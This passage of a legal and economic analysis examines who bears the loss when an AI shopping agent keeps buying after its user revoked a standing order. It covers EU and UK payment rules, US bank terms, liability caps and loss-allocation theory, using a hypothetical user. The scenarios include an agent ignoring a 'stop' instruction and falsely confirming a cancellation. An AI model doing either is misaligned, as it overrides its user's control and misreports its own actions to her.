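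| Stopping an agent that buys at irregular times | Probably possible by withdrawing consent to the series | Not under the stop-payment rule, but she can tell the bank the agent is no longer authorised |
| Reporting an unauthorised payment | Promptly, and within 13 months of the debit | Within 60 days of the statement, to avoid liability for later payments |

### The new EU regulation

The EU is about to replace most of these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Parliament still had to hold its second reading, and the chair of its economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged. European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up*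 (2026) doesn't list a vote on the regulation among the highlights of the late-November session.

According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the Regulation will enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, and most of it will apply 21 months later. Even if the EU published it on 1 January 2027, Dana would have to rely on the current rules until October 2028.

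The introductory recitals of the April compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keep the principle that a record of authentication isn't necessarily enough to prove authorisation. A bank that reasonably suspects fraud or gross negligence would have 15 business days to refund the payer or justify its refusal. The recitals describe gross negligence as a "significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a card and its security details together where others can easily find them. This supports the view that merely forgetting a standing order isn't gross negligence.

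The recitals also recognise that a payer's consent can be defective even if she completed every step, but only in discussing fraud. They describe criminals who manipulate people into paying, and they propose refunds for consumers tricked by someone posing as their bank. This reasoning doesn't help Dana in version D because nobody deceived her. Her consent was sound in March, and her circumstances changed afterwards.

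Another proposal would let users set spending limits for each payment instrument, per payment or over a period such as a week. Any limit that had allowed the usual €180 orders would also allow an outdated one for the same amount.

One recital would exclude payments made through a commercial agent who has an agreement to conclude purchases for the payer alone. This could work against users, because a provider might argue that the exclusion covers its service and that it therefore needs no licence. The European Banking Authority is to write guidelines on the exclusion.

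### The UK's plans

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) opened on 14 July. It acknowledges that the 2017 Regulations predate AI agents and asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The consultation closes on 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*. The 2017 Regulations still apply.

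Two of the Treasury's plans could affect standing instructions. First, it has committed to start revoking the statutory rules on strong authentication so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, can write more flexible ones. Users could then see many fewer prompts, and so lose some chances to notice an old order. Second, a payment initiation service could gain the right to lodge a mandate with the user's bank for a series of payments. If Dana's provider used such a mandate, the bank would at least have it on record and could cancel it when she called, whichever shop the agent chose next.

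Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named consent to multiple transactions as one of the biggest issues and doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes an agent's payments as the result of software interpreting "a standing set of objectives".

Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators might split authorisation into two stages. The first would cover whether the user authorised the agent to act and within what limits, such as a budget of £100 a month. The second would cover whether each payment stayed within those limits, and the company deploying the agent might bear some responsibility for this stage.

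Like a comparison of payment mandates, this two-stage scheme would catch an agent that overspends but not one that follows an outdated instruction. The June order would pass both stages even in version A. The scheme needs a further check that the authorisation was still in force at the time of payment. Article 64 and its UK equivalent already require this for a series of payments, so replacing them with the two-stage scheme could leave Dana worse off than she is now.

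## Contracts that assign the loss, and what the provider owes

While regulators consider new rules, companies are deciding in their contracts who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. In autumn 2026, several large US banks rewrote their online banking terms or announced that they would keep outside agents away from customers' money. These terms mainly concern agents that log in to online banking, so most of them probably don't apply to the June order if Dana's agent presents a card token at the shop's checkout. They would apply if the agent logged in to her bank and sent the shop $180 from there.

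### Banks that keep outside agents out

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that in one week in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said outside AI agents could not move customers' money. Schwab was turning away Meta's Muse dozens of times a week. The banks still let authorised services read balances.

One of the main reasons some banks restrict AI agents is that nobody has settled who is liable. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America will keep its restriction while it works out who bears the loss from payments that AI authorises. The bank also wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and it worries about customers who can't trace funds an agent has moved. JPMorgan fears thousands of "rogue agents" and won't admit any agents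 until its own protective tools are ready. The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) had warned in January that banks might unintentionally end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' errors.

The banks also have a lot of money at stake. An agent could move a customer's idle cash from a checking account, where the average US rate is 0.1%, to one that pays between 3.3% and 5%. Albu reports that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The liability problem is real, but even if it were solved, a ban on agents would help the banks keep those deposits.

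A ban on logging in doesn't affect card payments or determine who pays if an agent logs in with the customer's own password.

### Banks that treat an agent's acts as the customer's own

Citi (2026) added a section on outside AI agents to its online user agreement in November. The section cautions customers against using these agents and treats whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* announced similar terms taking effect on 24 November, and Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* announced similar terms taking effect on 14 January 2027. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for its website made users responsible for their agents' errors before the bank announced its ban.

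| Bank | How the bank treats the agent's acts | When the agent's permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Citi | As authorised, even if they conflict with the customer's instructions | Not addressed |
| Wells Fargo | Possibly as the customer's own requests | Not addressed in the bank's summary, though customers must manage the tool's access |
| Truist | Possibly as authorised, subject to applicable law | When the customer changes her login details or tells the bank |
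| JPMorgan Chase | As the user's responsibility, including acts beyond the agent's authority | Not addressed |

Citi belongs in both groups. It told the press that it doesn't allow outside agents to log in, but its terms only caution customers against using them and assign the loss to customers who use them anyway. Assigning the loss makes some sense, because a block can miss an agent that logs in with the customer's password and appears to be her. JPMorgan tries to prevent that through terms that require agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. Truist permits agents only through connection methods it has approved, and it hasn't approved any so far.

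These terms would hurt Dana in version A. "Stop buying that food" is an instruction, and Citi's terms cover an agent that acts against the customer's "prompts or other instructions". They also make her responsible for monitoring the agent. Truist's terms would also let the bank treat the payment as authorised, because she had neither told the bank nor changed her password.

In version B, Truist's terms protect Dana from the moment she tells the bank. They largely follow Regulation E, under which notice to the bank ends a customer's responsibility for someone she gave her card to. Changing the password is a useful alternative because it doesn't depend on a bank employee understanding what she wants. Under Citi's terms, Dana could argue that she no longer "permits" the agent's access once she has called, but the terms are unclear on this. Citi reserves the right to shut out any agent at any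 time, so it could choose to act on her call.

Banks had similar rules for human helpers before AI agents arrived. The March 2026 version of Citizens Bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions* makes a customer who shares her login responsible for the other person's payments, even those that exceed what she allowed. The rule is subject to the agreement's separate provisions on unauthorised use, which make it less harsh.

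### The ban on waiving consumer rights

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids any agreement that waives a right the Act gives a consumer, though a bank can offer more protection than the Act requires. In its published answers on electronic transfers, the CFPB applies this ban to a very similar clause, one that removes a customer's protection because she shared her account details with a third party.

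The ban helps customers only where the Act already protects them. In version A, Dana probably loses under the Act's exclusion for transfers by people she gave her means of access to, so the bank doesn't need a clause. The clause matters where she would otherwise win, as in version B or after a theft. Citi's terms go furthest on theft. If the login details she gave an agent leak, Citi treats whatever a stranger does with them as authorised. The Act would normally treat a thief's transfers as unauthorised and limit her share of the loss, and Citi can't remove that protection by contract.

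Whether a transfer is authorised under the Act depends on whether the person making it had actual authority. A customer can give that authority in a contract, but a clause can't preserve it after the customer withdraws it. If a clause could do that, a bank could also provide that every use of a debit card is authorised, and customers would lose the Act's protection against unauthorised transfers. A bank therefore can't rely on the argument that its clause waives nothing and only records what the customer has authorised.

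Wells Fargo's wording lets it treat an agent's requests "as if they came directly from you". This matters because a transfer that the consumer initiates herself can't be unauthorised. But the clause adds little if a court regards the agent as merely Dana's tool, since she would then have initiated the transfer anyway. And if the provider initiated it, the clause can't change that fact.

Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an agent had authority. For consumers, this conflicts with the Act, which requires banks to investigate reported errors. The exception for applicable law in Citi's terms is in the sentence about agents that exceed their authority, not the one about investigations. A court would probably still disregard the disclaimer in a consumer's case.

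Citi's agreement also covers small businesses, which the Act doesn't protect. The clause would therefore be easier to enforce against Dana's kennel than against Dana, although Article 4A also limits how far a bank can use a contract to change the rules on unauthorised payment orders.

A customer may still have trouble getting a court to hear any of these arguments. Bank of America added an arbitration clause to its online banking agreement, effective 18 May 2026. In a letter on the National Consumer Law Center's website, *Bank of America Adoption of Forced Arbitration Provisions* (2026), public interest groups objected that the clause takes away customers' access to the courts and to a jury. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticised the 60-day opt-out period, which it thought most customers would miss. It added that arbitration usually limits discovery, the process through which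 each side obtains the other's evidence.

The ban on waivers doesn't prevent this. In *Johnson v. West Suburban Bank* (2000), a federal appeals court held that a bank can require customers to arbitrate claims under the Act, because an arbitrator can apply the same rights. Dana would keep her protection under the Act, but she might find it harder to get the records that show what the bank knew.

### Unfair practices and the California review

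Regulators can challenge a clause without waiting for a customer to sue. Federal law forbids unfair, deceptive or abusive practices in consumer finance. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

Banks would argue that customers can avoid the injury by not using an agent, as Citi advises. That argument is reasonable for customers who have read the advice, but most won't have, since they accept changes to these agreements by continuing to use the bank's website or app. The argument also does little for someone like Dana in version A, who supervised her agent, noticed that her needs had changed and told it to stop.

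Deception may be the stronger charge, because a customer who learns that her bank treats everything an agent does as authorised may abandon a valid claim under the Act. In a 2024 circular, the CFPB took the view that unenforceable contract terms can be deceptive, and warned that a general exception for applicable law might not cure the problem. It withdrew the circular in 2025 with many other guidance documents, but the prohibition on deceptive practices remains in force.

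PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses from AI agents to customers. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) described regulators' interest in the same policies. Neither report describes a finding against a bank.

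In July, California launched a Business and Consumer Services Agency, which houses the state's financial regulator and has former CFPB director Rohit Chopra as its secretary. According to Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026), Chopra announced in August that the agency would investigate whether businesses use AI in ways that undermine long-standing consumer protections. The announcement concerned AI that businesses deploy, not the customers' own agents covered by the banks' terms.

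California's powers over the largest banks are limited because those banks hold federal charters. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that a state can sue a national bank to enforce state law but can't demand its records as a bank supervisor would. California could still sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of many federal laws as an unlawful practice under state law. A clause that violates the federal ban on waivers might qualify. Financial services lawyers in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* say private lawsuits are likely too.

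### American Express and Target

American Express, by contrast, has promised to protect its cardholders against some errors by AI agents. Whether such a promise covers an outdated instruction depends on what counts as an error. In version A, the agent buys after a plain "stop", which is an error in any ordinary sense. In version D, the agent did what Dana had asked, so there is no error to cover. In version E, the answer depends on whether the agent should have connected the vet's email with the order.

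Target's terms of sale reportedly make customers responsible for their agents' errors. A similar term at the dog-food shop would mostly confirm the likely result in version A, where the shop can already rely on apparent authority. The term would matter more if the agent suddenly ordered ten bags, because the shop might then have no reasonable basis for believing the agent had authority.

The term would bind Dana only if she had agreed to it. If it appeared only on a page that her agent read after she had told it to stop, the shop would need to show that the agent could still accept terms for her. A general rule about agents' errors shouldn't defeat her in version C, where she had specifically told the shop not to take the order. In version D the shop doesn't need the term, because the agent had authority to buy.

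### Liability caps in providers' terms

Dana's contract with the provider matters more than any of these, because card and bank disputes don't normally reach the provider. Providers' general terms have long capped the total a user can recover, whatever went wrong. The table applies the US consumer terms of three AI companies, as they stood in 2025, to the June order, assuming that Dana pays $20 a month and has a valid claim for the full $180.

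| Provider | Cap (whichever amount is greater) | Most she recovers if she subscribed on 1 March | Most she recovers if she has subscribed for over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100, or the past 12 months' fees | $100 | $180 |
| Anthropic | $100, or the past six months' fees | $100 | $120 |
| Google | $200, or the past 12 months' fees | $180 | $180 |

None of these general terms specifically covered outdated instructions or promised that a "stop" instruction would take effect within a set time. Terms written for newer shopping agents may be more precise. If they aren't, ordinary contract law has to fill the gap.

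Liability caps are a particular problem for standing instructions because the loss can repeat. If the agent ignored Dana's "stop" and placed four orders before she noticed, she would lose $720. Under OpenAI's 2025 formula, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however long they had subscribed.

Courts don't enforce every cap. California, for example, doesn't let a company limit its liability for fraud or wilful injury. Losing a message is usually carelessness, so a court would probably enforce a cap in version A. A provider that knew its stop function often failed and kept advertising it would be in a weaker position. UK law is stricter. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business must perform a service with reasonable care and can't exclude that duty in a consumer contract. An unfair cap also doesn't bind the consumer.

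### Claims for breach of contract and ignored instructions

To sue for breach of contract, Dana has to identify a promise that the provider broke. If the provider's help page tells users they can cancel a scheduled purchase in the chat, a court could well treat that as part of the contract. Even without such a statement, US courts commonly imply a duty to perform a service with reasonable care. Providers try to exclude this duty by offering the service "as is".

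In version A, she has a good reply to that exclusion. A service that buys things for people is of little use, and somewhat dangerous, if they can't stop it. A court may therefore hesitate to read "as is" as allowing the provider to ignore a cancellation.

If the provider is Dana's legal agent, she also has a claim for failure to follow instructions, even without a specific promise. A legal agent must act within its actual authority, which ended when her message arrived. But she must first show that the provider agreed to act for her, which the provider probably denies in its terms.

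### Negligence and product liability

US courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties to a contract, and leave the parties to the remedies in their contract. Dana may therefore be unable to sue the provider for negligence, even though it was careless with her message. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that a homeowner who alleged that his bank had mishandled his requests to modify his loans couldn't sue it for negligence. Dana's complaint is quite similar, since she too sent a request to a company that failed to deal with it properly.

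There are exceptions, and one could help her if the agent had replied on 8 June, "Done, I've cancelled the order", when it hadn't. A careless false statement can sometimes support a claim for financial loss. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its website's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded about C$650 in damages, so a claim over a modest sum can succeed.

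A US court doesn't have to follow a Canadian tribunal, and Dana would need to show that she relied on the false confirmation. That shouldn't be hard, because she would presumably have called the shop or the bank during the next six days if the agent had replied that it couldn't cancel the order.

The limit on financial losses also matters less if the provider is her legal agent. A legal agent owes a duty of loyalty, and courts award compensation for breach of that duty even without physical harm. The dispute about agency therefore affects more than one of her claims.

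Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. It is unlikely to help Dana, because it generally covers personal injury and damage to other property, not money spent on unwanted goods. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death. The EU's product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss either.

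The answer could change if the old food made the dog ill, because the law treats a pet as property. Dana would have to explain why the dog ate food she knew was wrong. Dana might recover the vet's bill if a dog-sitter who hadn't heard of the new diet opened the bag.

### Claims too small to bring

Even a strong claim for $180 may not be worth pursuing, because the filing fee for a consumer arbitration can be more. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), companies can generally require customers to arbitrate one by one, which prevents thousands of users with the same small loss from suing together.

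Some arbitration clauses, including the one in OpenAI's 2025 terms, still let users sue in small claims court. Filing there typically costs far less than the $180 at stake, and Dana wouldn't need a lawyer. In version A, her main evidence would be a dated copy of her message. The provider might well refund the money rather than send someone to contest the claim. But a provider that refunds only the few users who sue has little financial reason to fix the fault.

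Banks have more bargaining power than individual customers. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is writing liability rules with agent developers. If those rules require a provider to reimburse the bank for payments made after a cancellation, the bank could refund Dana and recover the money from the provider. The rules could instead confirm that the customer bears the loss.

### The provider's best defence

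The provider's best defence is that Dana controlled the risk. She chose the shop, the $200 limit and the monthly schedule, and she could have required the agent to ask before each purchase. She could see every order in her email and on her card statement. She knew much more about her dog than the provider did. On this view, a company that charges $20 a month shouldn't have to cover the losses of users who forget what they asked for.

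This argument is persuasive in version D, where the provider had no reason to think anything had changed. It is stronger if the product asks for approval by default and Dana turned the prompts off. PYMNTS's research found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before completing a purchase, so a user who turns the prompts off has made a deliberate choice.

In version A, the defence largely fails, because Dana used the control that the provider gave her and it didn't work. A low spending limit would have reduced the loss, but the lack of one wouldn't excuse the agent's failure to obey her. She couldn't have prevented the June charge by seeing it afterwards, but seeing it could matter for later orders, because a person who suffers a breach of contract can't recover losses she could reasonably have avoided. If she noticed the charge on 15 June and did nothing, the provider could refuse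 to pay for July. If she told the agent again to stop, she would have a good answer to that refusal, though after one failure a court might expect her to contact the shop or the bank as well.

Her message was also clear and arrived six days before the order, so she should win for breach of contract, subject to any cap.

Version E is much less certain. Dana knew about the new diet because the vet had written to her, and she could have cancelled the order in seconds. If the agent never opened the email and the provider never promised to use email to keep orders up to date, her claim probably fails.

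Dana has a better claim if the provider advertised an assistant that notices changes in a user's life and adjusts their plans. Her claim is stronger still if the log shows that the agent opened the vet's email on 8 June, added "new diet" to her calendar and still ordered the old food on 14 June. The provider could then hardly argue that only Dana knew about the change. A court might still reduce her damages because she knew too, particularly in a negligence claim, where many states divide a loss according to fault. Contract law usually doesn't divide losses this way, so she could recover all, some or none of the $180 depending on which claim she brings.

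## Which party should bear the loss

The existing rules were not designed for outdated instructions, so they may give poor results in Dana's case. In 1987, Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin proposed three principles for deciding who should bear losses from consumer payments. Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* lists them as loss spreading, loss reduction and loss imposition.

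Under the principle of loss spreading, the loss should fall on the party that can share it among many people. Losing $180 may hurt Dana, but a bank with a million customers can recover it by charging each of them about a fiftieth of a cent.

If the aim is to reduce losses, the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost should bear it. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, a concept that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed around 1970. The cost of prevention includes time and inconvenience as well as money. If every precaution costs more than the losses it would prevent, letting the losses happen is cheaper.

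Loss imposition concerns the cost of deciding who pays. Working out whether Dana or her provider was careless could easily cost more than $180, so a simple rule that is sometimes wrong may be better than an accurate one that requires a hearing.

These principles often conflict. A bank spreads losses well, but if it always pays, users have less reason to cancel old orders and providers less reason to build a reliable stop function. Making whoever was at fault bear the loss encourages everyone to take care, but makes each dispute expensive to resolve. A rule that the user always pays is very cheap to run but does nothing to spread the loss.

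If only the bank can reduce a loss, Cooter and Rubin would make it pay whether or not it was careless. If the consumer can take precautions too, they favour "strict and divided liability, with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion". US law similarly limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. But Cooter and Rubin's conclusions are about consumers and financial institutions, and an AI agent adds a third party, its provider.

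In theory, who pays shouldn't affect prevention. If the bank bore the loss and the provider could prevent it cheaply, the bank could pay the provider to do so. Levitin argues in *Private Disordering* (2011) that card payments involve too many participants for this kind of bargaining. In his view, the most powerful party sets the rules, and the loss often falls on whoever will keep using the system as its price rises, even if they can do little to prevent the loss.

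Douglass, in *An examination of the fraud liability shift in consumer card-based payment systems*, describes what can happen when one party pays for a precaution and another benefits. Visa and Mastercard had each developed a password check for online purchases, but few cardholders used it. Banks had little reason to promote it, because the benefit went mainly to merchants and a completed check moved liability for fraud from the merchant to the bank. A provider that never pays when a cancellation is ignored may similarly have little reason to pass cancellations on.

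### The user or the bank

The best argument for leaving the loss with the user is that only she knows when she has changed her mind. She also chose the agent and decided how much freedom to give it. Similar reasoning is used in US cheque law. An employer generally bears the loss if an employee responsible for cheques forges an endorsement, because the employer was better placed to choose and supervise that employee.

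There is some evidence that people watch their accounts more closely when they have more to lose. In a 2004 US survey that Facciolo cites, 43.0% of households that had a credit card misused discovered it only through an outside event, such as a call about an unpaid bill. For other existing accounts, where the law protects consumers less, the figure was 25.7%. Facciolo suggests that the liability rules may explain the difference, but people may also notice sooner when money disappears from a bank account.

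However, people have limited attention. Facciolo mentions a New York Times columnist who writes about online shopping and took sixteen months to notice a $10 monthly charge, and a couple who paid a website $75 a month for five years without realising. They were already losing money, and that didn't make them check. In versions A, B and C, Dana did notice the change and told someone. Making her pay in those versions can only encourage her to tell three companies instead of one.

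A bank, by contrast, can spread losses, stop a payment before money leaves the account, and handle disputes through departments it already has. Facciolo quotes Ronald Mann's view that changing a payment system's design is the most effective way to reduce losses, and that only the system's operator can do so. Mann also thought that users would stay reasonably careful even if banks bore every loss, partly because reversing a charge is a hassle.

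American Express seems to think bearing some of these losses is good business. Luke Gebb, its head of global innovation, reasons that the company already has processes for disputed transactions, that agents will improve, and that cardholders who trust agents will bring it more transactions (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*).

According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the planned protection will cover only purchases by registered agents that deviate from a purchase intent the cardholder has confirmed. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. These terms exclude version D. In version A, coverage depends on whether Dana's "stop" changed the intent that American Express has on record. The company also plans to let cardholders manage active intents in its app, so Dana might be able to change that record herself.

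The question hardly arises yet. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that users confirm each purchase before checkout in the first product built on these tools.

The usual objection to making banks pay is that users become careless. Douglass cites a Canadian study in which 60% of people didn't shield their PIN when they thought nobody was watching. A user who knows the bank will refund any unwanted order has little reason to cancel old standing instructions. She could even keep an instruction running and dispute the order whenever it arrives at a bad time.

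Another objection is that prices could rise. Banks could recover their losses through card fees, and merchants could respond by raising prices for all consumers. *Who Pays for Payments?* (Egan, Matvos and colleagues, 2026) studies this response with US data. If prices rose, people who have never used an AI agent would help pay for other people's forgotten orders.

A bank can also avoid liability by refusing all agents. *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in November 2026 JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit cards that its customers had given them. Such a block would have stopped Dana's unwanted order in June, but also the three orders she wanted.

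### The merchant or the provider

The merchant can take the goods back. If the shop could resell a sealed bag of dog food, the mistake would waste only perhaps $20 in shipping and handling, and it would matter much less who paid. It therefore makes sense to require users to offer goods back before they claim money from anyone, as American Express plans to do. Dana's shop refuses returns, which may be reasonable for prescription food.

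If returns aren't possible, making the merchant bear the loss does little to prevent losses it can't foresee, as in versions A and B. The merchant could only refuse all agents or raise its prices. Merchants that depend on card sales may be the kind of party Levitin has in mind, one that bears losses because it has little choice.

The provider has far more control. It decides how the agent stores corrections, whether a cancellation reaches the scheduled order, and whether the card network is notified. Mann's argument for making the operator of a payment system bear losses now applies at least as well to the provider as to the bank. FBT Gibbons expects control over the permission system, the quality of each party's records, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the order to determine who bears the loss in practice.

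A small provider may be unable to pay for the losses it causes. Suppose a provider with 5,000 users releases a faulty update that makes its agent place one cancelled order for each of them. At $180 an order, the losses come to $900,000. If the provider becomes insolvent, its users' valid claims will go unpaid.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, suggest requiring high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum that guarantees payment of claims. *Acting with AI* notes that insurers have begun to offer liability cover for AI, but warns that insurance alone can weaken the incentive to take care. Compulsory cover would also make it harder for small companies to compete with large ones. Banks could instead refund users and bear the risk that a provider fails, which would give banks a reason to vet the providers they deal with.

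### What prevention costs: an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a provider has 500,000 users, and its agents place 2,000 unwanted orders a month at $180 each. The monthly losses are $360,000. In every case, the user had already told the agent to stop. There are three possible precautions:

- **Provider checks:** the provider looks for a cancellation before every order, at a cost of $60,000 a month, and prevents 80% of the losses.
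- **Bank blocks:** banks try to recognise and block the unwanted payments, at a cost of $400,000, and prevent 50%.
- **User checks:** every user reviews their standing instructions once a month. This takes $2 worth of each person's time, or $1,000,000 in total, and prevents 60%.

| Precaution | Cost | Losses prevented | Losses left | Cost plus losses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
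| Provider checks | $60,000 | $288,000 | $72,000 | $132,000 |
| Bank blocks | $400,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $580,000 |
| User checks | $1,000,000 | $216,000 | $144,000 | $1,144,000 |

The provider is the cheapest cost avoider, meaning the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost. Preventing a dollar of loss costs the provider about 21 cents, the banks $2.22 and the users $4.63, so only the provider's checks save more than they cost.

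Making the provider pay for unwanted orders saves $228,000 a month overall, because the provider will then run the checks, which cut its monthly bill from $360,000 to $132,000. Banks that have to pay won't build the blocks, because doing so would raise their bill to $580,000. They will keep paying $360,000 a month unless they can persuade the provider to act. Users who bear the loss will likewise skip the monthly review.

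Cheaper blocks at the banks wouldn't change which single precaution is best. Even if the blocks were free, they would leave $180,000 of losses, which is more than the provider's checks and the losses they miss cost together. Blocks might be worth adding to the provider's checks if they were cheap, but they cost $400,000 and would save only $36,000 if they caught half of the remaining $72,000 of losses.

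Loss spreading leads to the same answer here. If the provider passes the full $132,000 on to its users, each pays about 26 cents more a month on a $20 subscription. If the provider does not bear the loss, 2,000 users would each lose $180.

### When only the user knows

Suppose the same 2,000 orders resemble version D. The users no longer want the goods but have told nobody. The provider's checks find no cancellations, so they prevent nothing and add $60,000 to the $360,000 of losses. The bank blocks fail for the same reason. The users' monthly review still prevents $216,000 of losses, but it costs $1,000,000. Taking no precautions and accepting the losses is the cheapest option in the table.

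A much cheaper precaution is for users to send a message when they know something has changed, such as a dog's diet. The $1,000,000 pays for half a million people to review their orders, when only 2,000 have anything to change. If sending a message takes a dollar's worth of time and 60% of those 2,000 users do it, they spend $1,200 in total and prevent $216,000 in losses. Leaving the loss with users who tell nobody gives them a reason to send that message, but it won't help people who have forgotten that the order exists.

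Real losses will be a mixture of both kinds. Let q be the share of the $360,000 that comes from orders placed after the user said "stop". The provider's checks prevent 80% of that share, so they are worth their cost if:

0.8 × q × $360,000 > $60,000

This is true when q is more than about 21%. There is too little evidence on outdated instructions to estimate q, but on these figures the checks save more than they cost even if most of the unwanted orders come from users who told nobody.

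### A rule that moves the loss with notice

These results support a rule that the user bears the loss until a clear revocation reaches a designated channel. After that, whoever failed to pass on the revocation or act on it would bear the loss. Budnitz (2008) notes in *Technology as the Driver* that US law already requires a customer who stops a cheque to give the bank time to act.

The designated channels should include the places where people naturally give such instructions, such as the agent's chat, the bank's app and phone line, and the shop's cancellation page. A company shouldn't be able to designate only a form that few users will find. A revocation is clear if an ordinary reader would know which orders it ends.

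The recipient also needs some time to respond. Let r be the time when the revocation arrives, g the time the rule allows for acting on it, and p the time of the payment:

- if p < r + g, the user bears the loss;
- if p ≥ r + g, the party that failed to act bears it.

Dana sent her revocation on 8 June and the agent paid on 14 June, so the result is the same for any g up to six days. A day would be more than enough for software, though a small shop where a person reads the messages might need two or three.

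The user shouldn't have to find out which company failed. Her bank could refund her first and then recover the money from the company responsible. Credit card issuers already tend to carry the cost of an AI agent's error in the short term (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2026).

This rule reduces losses by charging the party that could have prevented them. It should also be fairly cheap to apply, because in most cases the parties only need to establish whether and when a message arrived. Its main weakness is that a user who has told nobody bears the whole loss. Budnitz argues that consumers should have certain minimum protections even if they reduce efficiency. Someone who shares that view might limit a silent user's loss to the first one or two unwanted orders, but it isn't obvious who should pay for the rest, since no company did anything wrong.

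### The rule applied to Dana's five versions

| Version | Did a clear revocation reach a designated channel? | Who bears the $180? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, the agent's chat | The provider |
| B | Yes, the bank's phone line | The bank |
| C | Yes, if she used one of the shop's designated channels | The shop |
| D | No | Dana |
| E | No | Dana, unless the rule makes an exception |

The rule would make the biggest difference in version A. Under current US law, Dana usually has to bear the loss and then pursue the provider herself.

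Version B is straightforward if the agent has only one way to pay. It is harder if the bank blocks its own card and the agent pays with a card from another bank. The first bank may have no way to contact the provider. Dana should bear the loss if the first bank warned her on 8 June that she must also tell the agent, but the bank should bear it if it assured her that the agent could no longer buy anything. Version C has a similar limit, because a shop can refuse only its own sales. If the agent bought the food elsewhere, the shop that received Dana's message would owe her nothing.

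Version E is the hardest to decide. Dana revoked nothing, so the basic rule leaves the loss with her. The provider would then pay nothing even if its agent had read the vet's email and ordered the old food anyway. But if opening an email always counted as notice, providers might stop their agents from reading email, including messages that would help users.

A narrow exception could apply when the agent's records contain the new fact. In that case, both Dana and the provider could have prevented the order, so Cooter and Rubin's approach would suggest dividing the loss without assessing how careless each had been. With a $50 limit on her share, Dana would pay $50 and the provider $130.

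### Disputed evidence

Suppose Dana says she typed "stop" on 8 June, and the provider says no such message arrived. Since the provider controls the log, *Acting with AI* would allow a court to count missing records against the provider or make it prove its case.

Making the provider bear the loss whenever a user claims to have cancelled an instruction would reward users who never sent a cancellation. Automatic receipts would settle most of these disputes. If the provider sends a dated receipt for every cancellation and the user has none, the user's claim looks doubtful. If the provider doesn't send receipts, it should have to show from a complete log that it received no cancellation.

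Dana should bear the loss if her message was unclear, unless the agent replied that it had cancelled the order. The provider could then hardly argue that the agent didn't understand her.

The companies may also blame each other. In version A, the provider might say that it forwarded the cancellation to the bank, while the bank says that nothing arrived. FBT Gibbons notes that each company tends to have only part of the record. It lists five gaps in the evidence that are likely to decide such cases, and one of them is which permissions were in force at the exact moment of purchase. The rule therefore needs a receipt at every step. The provider would bear the loss unless it can show that the bank received the cancellation, in which case the bank would bear it.

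FBT Gibbons also expects the party with the best records to control how a dispute is framed. Under this rule, that advantage would still matter, but mostly in disputes between companies, because Dana would already have her refund.

### Two proposals from 2026

Zhang and Xu mainly ask whether a platform may stop a customer from using an AI agent inside her account. In their economic model, the user, the provider and the platform each invest before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can shut agents out at will, it can also demand a larger share later, so users and providers invest too little. If users have an unconditional right to use agents, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu therefore favour protecting access only for certified agents, with a certification that includes a test of whether users can revoke permission.

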